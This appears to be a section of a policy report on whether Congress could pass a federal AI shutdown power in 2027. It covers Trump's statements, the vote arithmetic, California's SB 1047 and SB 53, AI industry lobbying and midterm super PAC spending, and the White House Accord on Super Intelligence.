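Critics use "doomerism" to mean the belief that AI is likely to destroy humanity, and calling a bill doomerism dismisses its premise. Vice President JD Vance made a subtler version of the charge in September, when he found it "a little bit weird" that AI companies were begging for regulation and suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse". Three-quarters of the public distrust the companies' leaders, so many voters may share his suspicion. But distrust of the companies is also a good reason to let someone else shut down their systems,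 and sponsors could make that argument.

It is hard to know which of these arguments moves legislators. No one seems to have published a survey of members of Congress about a shutdown power, and researchers who have surveyed American policymakers on AI have tended to reach local officials, who have no vote on a federal bill. Experiments on voters are little more relevant. The AI Policy Institute found that support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative to a ban included safety rules. Nobody seems to have tested whether "kill switch" wins more or fewer votes than a duller phrase such as "emergency shutdown order". Sponsors could test this for a small fraction of the cost of a campaign.

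### What Trump has said

News reports and campaigners often cite Trump as a supporter of an AI kill switch, based on a three-word reply in an interview that Fox Business broadcast on 15 April. When the host asked whether the government should have safeguards on AI, such as a "kill switch", Trump said "There should be", according to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026). They had been discussing whether AI could undermine confidence in banks. The next day, Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) presented the remark as an endorsement.

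Trump did give that answer, but he gave it before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in July, and he did not endorse any particular mechanism or legal power. He may have meant that companies should have an off switch, that the government should control one, or only that there should be some kind of safeguards.

The reply came as the administration was changing its tone. Anthropic had just announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely, and officials worried about attacks on banks. Trump called for care and some regulation, according to the public radio station WVXU (2026). By early May he was reportedly considering an executive order on how to evaluate frontier systems before release, a shift that Fortune (2026) called a "head-spinning policy pirouette". On 21 May he postponed signing an AI order, and the one he signed on 2 June made testing voluntary.

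Trump's tone hardened in September, when AI companies' leaders were calling for a slowdown. On 10 September, Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, quoted him as saying that we "always have something to stop them". Three days later he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reports that he then called fears that superintelligence might threaten human existence a hoax and promised an "AI Force". He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things.

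He was milder again in early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Trump has changed his mind about rules for companies several times, but he has never objected to the government stopping a dangerous system, and he has boasted of doing it. He objects to slowing the industry and to limits on his own judgment, so he might sign a bill that gave his officials a shutdown power with few conditions, especially if it also preempted state laws. A Democratic Congress would want to attach strict conditions, which would be the provisions most likely to provoke a veto.

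### The count for January 2027

Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, including two independents who sit with them, and Republicans will have 44. *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson) cites an NBC News estimate that Democrats will have 259 House seats and Republicans 176. AP's *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) had confirmed all but one of those Democratic seats by 22 November. The table assumes that every member attends and every Democrat votes yes.

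| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate (cloture) | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Sponsors seem able to find the four Republican senators they would need for cloture. Kennedy and Hawley have already sponsored AI safety bills, although neither bill would let an official order a shutdown in an emergency. Sponsors would need one more Republican for each Democrat who voted no, and several of the new Democratic senators come from states that usually vote Republican. If five Democrats voted no, sponsors would need nine Republicans for cloture and sixteen to override a veto.

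Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution and George Washington University, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win over four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the ideological center. A dozen would be enough to override a veto. But a president's objection can quickly shrink such a coalition, as Reagan's veto of the 1982 oil bill did.

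Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks such coalitions are no longer inconceivable, particularly for proposals that return authority from the president to Congress. A bare shutdown power would instead give the executive branch new authority. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the proposals Wallach describes because its exclusivity clause would also bind the president, but the clause would give Trump another reason to veto the bill.

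An override would be harder in the Senate, where it would need the votes of eleven Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators. In the House it would need 31, about 18 percent of the party's members. Republican absences would help, because an override needs two-thirds of those voting, whereas cloture needs 60 votes regardless of attendance. If seven Republican senators stayed away, an override would need 62 votes, only six of them from Republicans.

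## Industry lobbying, campaign money and voluntary commitments

The companies that a shutdown law would cover also influence how legislators vote. Their first big fight over shutdown was over a 2024 California bill that would have required them to be able to switch off their own models. The companies won, mostly by attacking other parts of the bill.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", halting the training and switching off every copy of the model that it controlled. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off customers who used them for such models. Developers would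 also have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill required developers to have a kill switch, but no official could have ordered them to use it, though the state attorney general could have asked a court to step in. The fight over the bill therefore tested support for the preparations that a shutdown order depends on, and only indirectly tested support for such an order.

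The California Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May, before most of the industry had mobilized. *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) describes the version under attack in June. It would have required developers to guarantee to a new state agency that they would not build models with "a hazardous capability", such as helping to make biological weapons. Slashdot's *California AI Bill Sparks Backlash from Silicon Valley Giants* reports critics' claims that the bill would force start-ups to leave California and burden smaller companies for the sake of hypothetical risks. In ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the start-up executive Gregor Hofer compares the reaction to the campaign against the EU's AI Act.

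Meta, Google, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on catastrophic risks should come from the federal government. Eight California Democrats in the US House asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. One of them, Scott Peters, now backs the FRONTIER Act, which would let a federal official stop a model.

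Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk, and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Anthropic asked for amendments in July and wrote in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

To win votes, Wiener dropped the new state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He had already narrowed the shutdown duty to copies that a developer still controlled, which met the strongest objection to it, from companies that publish their models' weights and cannot recall them.

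The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by more than three to one. Nine senators voted no, up from one in May. Congress's 1982 oil bill also lost support after a powerful opponent, in that case the president, spoke against it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the veto message he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a model's size and cost are poor guides to its danger, that small specialized models might be just as harmful, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public false confidence. He wanted rules that took account of how people used a system and rested on better evidence. He did not criticize the shutdown requirement.

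Newsom's later record makes these reasons look incomplete. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the feature he had objected to. It also relies on a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on the richest companies, but it leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. A more likely explanation for his change of mind is that SB 53 required much less of companies. Anthropic endorsed it, and the other large developers fought it less hard than they had fought SB 1047.

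Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of that threshold, and the California legislature has not overridden a governor for more than forty years.

New York's frontier AI law had a similar history. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, and the American Innovators Network lobbied unsuccessfully against it in the legislature. They and others then pressed Governor Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). She negotiated away its strictest clause before signing. In both states, the industry got much of what it wanted from the governor after losing in the legislature.

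### Where the companies stand on shutdown orders

Anthropic's position has changed the most since 2024. It had asked Wiener to limit enforcement that preceded any harm, but the draft bill that leaked in October 2026 would let the federal government block a model based on a threat. Anthropic's models had become far more capable by then. The Commerce Department had also taken two of them offline under a trade statute, so the company had its own reasons to prefer a law with defined limits.

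Anthropic appears to be the only leading developer that has publicly proposed such a power. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's xAI do not seem to have taken a public position on the shutdown provisions of the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act, and their statements about regulation in general are a poor guide to their views on those provisions. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a national framework that was "purely voluntary" and would override state laws. OpenAI had earlier told California to leave the subject to Washington. Google wanted a single framework focused on national security, and Meta wanted federal law to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's agenda. These requests predate the Hugging Face breach, and by September 2026 leaders of some of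 the same companies were publicly supporting a slowdown.

Membership of a trade body makes a company's position even harder to determine. Obsolete reports that TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state frontier AI laws until Congress adopted national standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called the ten-year version "far too blunt an instrument" in an op-ed quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. His main objection was to a freeze without a federal plan, so the two positions can be reconciled, but a legislator who heard from both TechNet and Anthropic might not have known what Anthropic wanted.

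The trade bodies have argued mainly against duties that apply before anything goes wrong. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and others complained that the New York bill would impose a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" on developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). In a letter to Tennessee senators, NetChoice (2026) called another bill on frontier developers vague and unworkable, and said it would conflict with federal deregulation policy.

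A standby power alone would avoid the first of these complaints, because it requires nothing of a company in advance. The electricity industry accepted emergency orders in 2010 while opposing lasting rules, and AI companies might make the same distinction. But an order to a power company usually concerns part of its network, whereas an order to an AI developer could take its main product off the market. The companies may have stayed silent because they don't mind the power, because they expect the bills to fail anyway, or because they prefer to object in private to an idea that polls well.

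### The arguments against the power

The companies' most sympathetic argument is about their customers. A business that knows an official could cut off its AI supplier may sign up with a second one as insurance, which would cost the leading developers sales even if nobody ever issued an order. This cost is real but small, because AI services already fail for ordinary reasons and prudent customers plan for outages.

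Companies also worry about secrecy, because to show that they can shut a model down, they would have to give officials details of their systems that would be useful to an intruder. The House bill would exempt this information from public-records requests. Outsiders worry that officials will keep too much secret. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies objected in September that the administration was keeping its framework for voluntary model reviews confidential. If officials can also keep the grounds for a shutdown order secret, rival companies and customers cannot tell a real emergency from a pretext. Publishing the reasons after a short delay, once the company has fixed the flaw, would address most of both concerns.

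Fear of misuse divides the industry, because an order against one developer sends its customers to the others. A company on good terms with the administration may even see some advantage in the power, while one fighting the administration in court, as Anthropic was in June, has the most to fear. Developers are therefore less likely to unite against a shutdown law than against a tax or a licensing system, which would burden all of them.

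Competition with China is a weaker argument against the House bill than against a pause, because a company ordered under the bill to stop running a model or serving it to users could keep training the next one. The FRONTIER Act does cover development, but only for limited periods.

Developers' own warnings also make it harder for them to argue that the danger is imaginary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Prospectuses list remote risks to protect a company from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects, but a bill's sponsor could still cite it to a doubtful colleague. After the midterms, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies in a client note, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), to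 check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Federal law requires lobbyists to report their spending every quarter. OpenAI reported about $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and roughly $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and roughly $3 million for the same years. Meta reported more than $24 million in 2024 and about $26 million in 2025, but its lobbyists also work on privacy, taxes and competition law.

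The reports list the bills that lobbyists discussed, but filers do not have to disclose which side the client took or how much it spent on each bill, so the reports cannot show what any company spent on the AI Kill Switch Act. The growth in total spending does show that developers with almost no presence in Washington in 2023 now have one.

Companies and their executives spent far more on the midterms, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, dominated federal races. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing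 the lawmakers who push them. Together, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

| Group | Main funders | Notable spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores; $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Bores lost; Graham lost |
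| Public First | Anthropic; Dario Amodei ($1 million) | About $15 million for Bores; $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Bores lost; Evans lost |
| California Leads | Mostly Meta and Google | $17 million on state legislative races | Almost all its candidates won |
| Grow California | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, and the investor Tim Draper | $24 million on state legislative races | Almost all its candidates won |

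*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be used for elections. Meta concentrated on the states, where it planned at the start of the year to spend $65 million.

The largest contest was the June primary for a safe Democratic seat in New York City. Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law. The two networks spent more than $21 million for and against him, over two-fifths of their primary spending. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without putting an opponent of such laws in Congress. Bores told Sledge that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

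After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The biggest exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*) counted AI and cryptocurrency money together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election.

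These defeats are weaker evidence of a public revolt than they seem. Democrats won almost everywhere, so most Republicans backed by AI money would have lost anyway. Both camps backed losing Republicans, including one in Alabama whom Public First had helped in his primary. Many of the ads were also about issues other than AI. Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 online campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA, and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

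AI money became a target in campaign ads. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads on holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. One ad criticized Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for being backed by an AI super PAC, and she lost. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies and wants Democrats to believe that this message won. Most of the ads concerned data centers, living costs or corruption, so the winners did not promise voters a shutdown law. But a new senator such as Andrews has little reason to fear the industry when a shutdown bill faces a cloture vote.

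The industry did much better in California. Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races*, reports that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on legislative contests, much of it to help moderate Democrats beat more progressive ones. At least nine of these moderates won. One was Mark Pulido, who ran for an Assembly seat against Ada Briceño, a labor leader endorsed by the state party. Outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him before the June primary, and Briceño blames that money for her defeat.

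This matters more for shutdown powers than the South Carolina result does, because California is the most likely place for such a power to pass in 2027. Nine members cannot stop an ordinary bill in a legislature with so many Democrats, but they might block one that needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to take effect immediately, or weaken it in committee.

### What the money can prove

Campaign records show who gave money and which candidates it supported, but not whether it changed anyone's vote. Donors choose candidates who already agree with them and often choose ones who are certain to win, so their success rates can be misleading. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races, but according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), it won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

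Political scientists have tried to determine whether contributions change legislators' votes or go to legislators who already agree with the donors. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three-quarters of the results, contributions had no detectable effect or seemed to move votes against the donors' wishes. Members' party and ideology, and their voters' views, explained far more of how they voted.

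Money may matter more before a vote. In an experiment Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with members who had donated to campaigns, and told a randomly chosen set of the offices that the visitors were donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to attend. Such access could affect which bills get a hearing, and the House bill has so far stalled for lack of a committee vote.

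Congress has not held a shutdown vote that either kind of study could examine. The records also don't capture the threat of spending. A member who watched Leading the Future spend millions against Bores might avoid the subject even if the network spent nothing in that member's district. Some of the spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's analysis, says the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

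The industry's money did not save the moratorium on state AI laws, and it won few close elections. It has a better record in state primaries, negotiations over a bill's details and private appeals to governors, which few people watch. A shutdown power is a prominent idea, but its legal text would be technical, so companies might weaken the wording rather than oppose the idea.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

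On 29 September 2026, two years after Newsom's veto, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the Accord asks of each company. The company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should test those controls, an outside auditor should test them again, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no legal duties and has no penalties.

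It also had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

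Critics say voluntary commitments take the place of law. The Accord partly supports this view, since Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and his adviser David Sacks treated the signing as the end of the matter. But members of Congress have kept writing bills, including the SAFE AI Act outline and a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Neither House bill with a shutdown power had received a committee vote before the Accord, so the Accord cannot have caused that delay. It is more likely to matter later, if Trump needs a reason to veto a bill or a doubtful senator needs a reason to oppose cloture.

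Supporters say that voluntary commitments help lead to laws. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models, and SB 53 made such plans compulsory in California the next year. Seven companies made safety promises to President Joe Biden's White House in July 2023, but more than three years later Congress had still not made them binding.

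The electricity industry shows how long it can take to make voluntary standards compulsory. After a huge blackout in 1965, power companies wrote their own reliability standards and followed them voluntarily for almost four decades. Proposals to make the standards compulsory had been before Congress for several years when another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in August 2003. Congress passed the law in 2005. The voluntary standards gave legislators something ready to adopt, but they did so only in response to the 2003 blackout.

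The Accord could make an auditing law easier to pass. A company that already pays an auditor loses little when a law requires one, and members of Congress who worry about costs would have less to object to. The law would still have to add a good deal to the Accord. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, for example, would have given auditors full access to a company's records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast.

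The Accord does much less to support a shutdown power. None of its four layers involves a government order, and the auditors report to the company's board, so an official might never learn that an auditor had found a dangerous model. A member of Congress could fairly argue that the Accord covers everyday safety but not emergencies, though a member who doubts the danger could just as easily argue that the companies now have the problem under control.

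The two deadlines will soon test that second claim. The new Congress meets between them, on 3 January. If a company misses a deadline, sponsors can argue that promises are not enough. If all six comply, opponents of a law will have a stronger argument.
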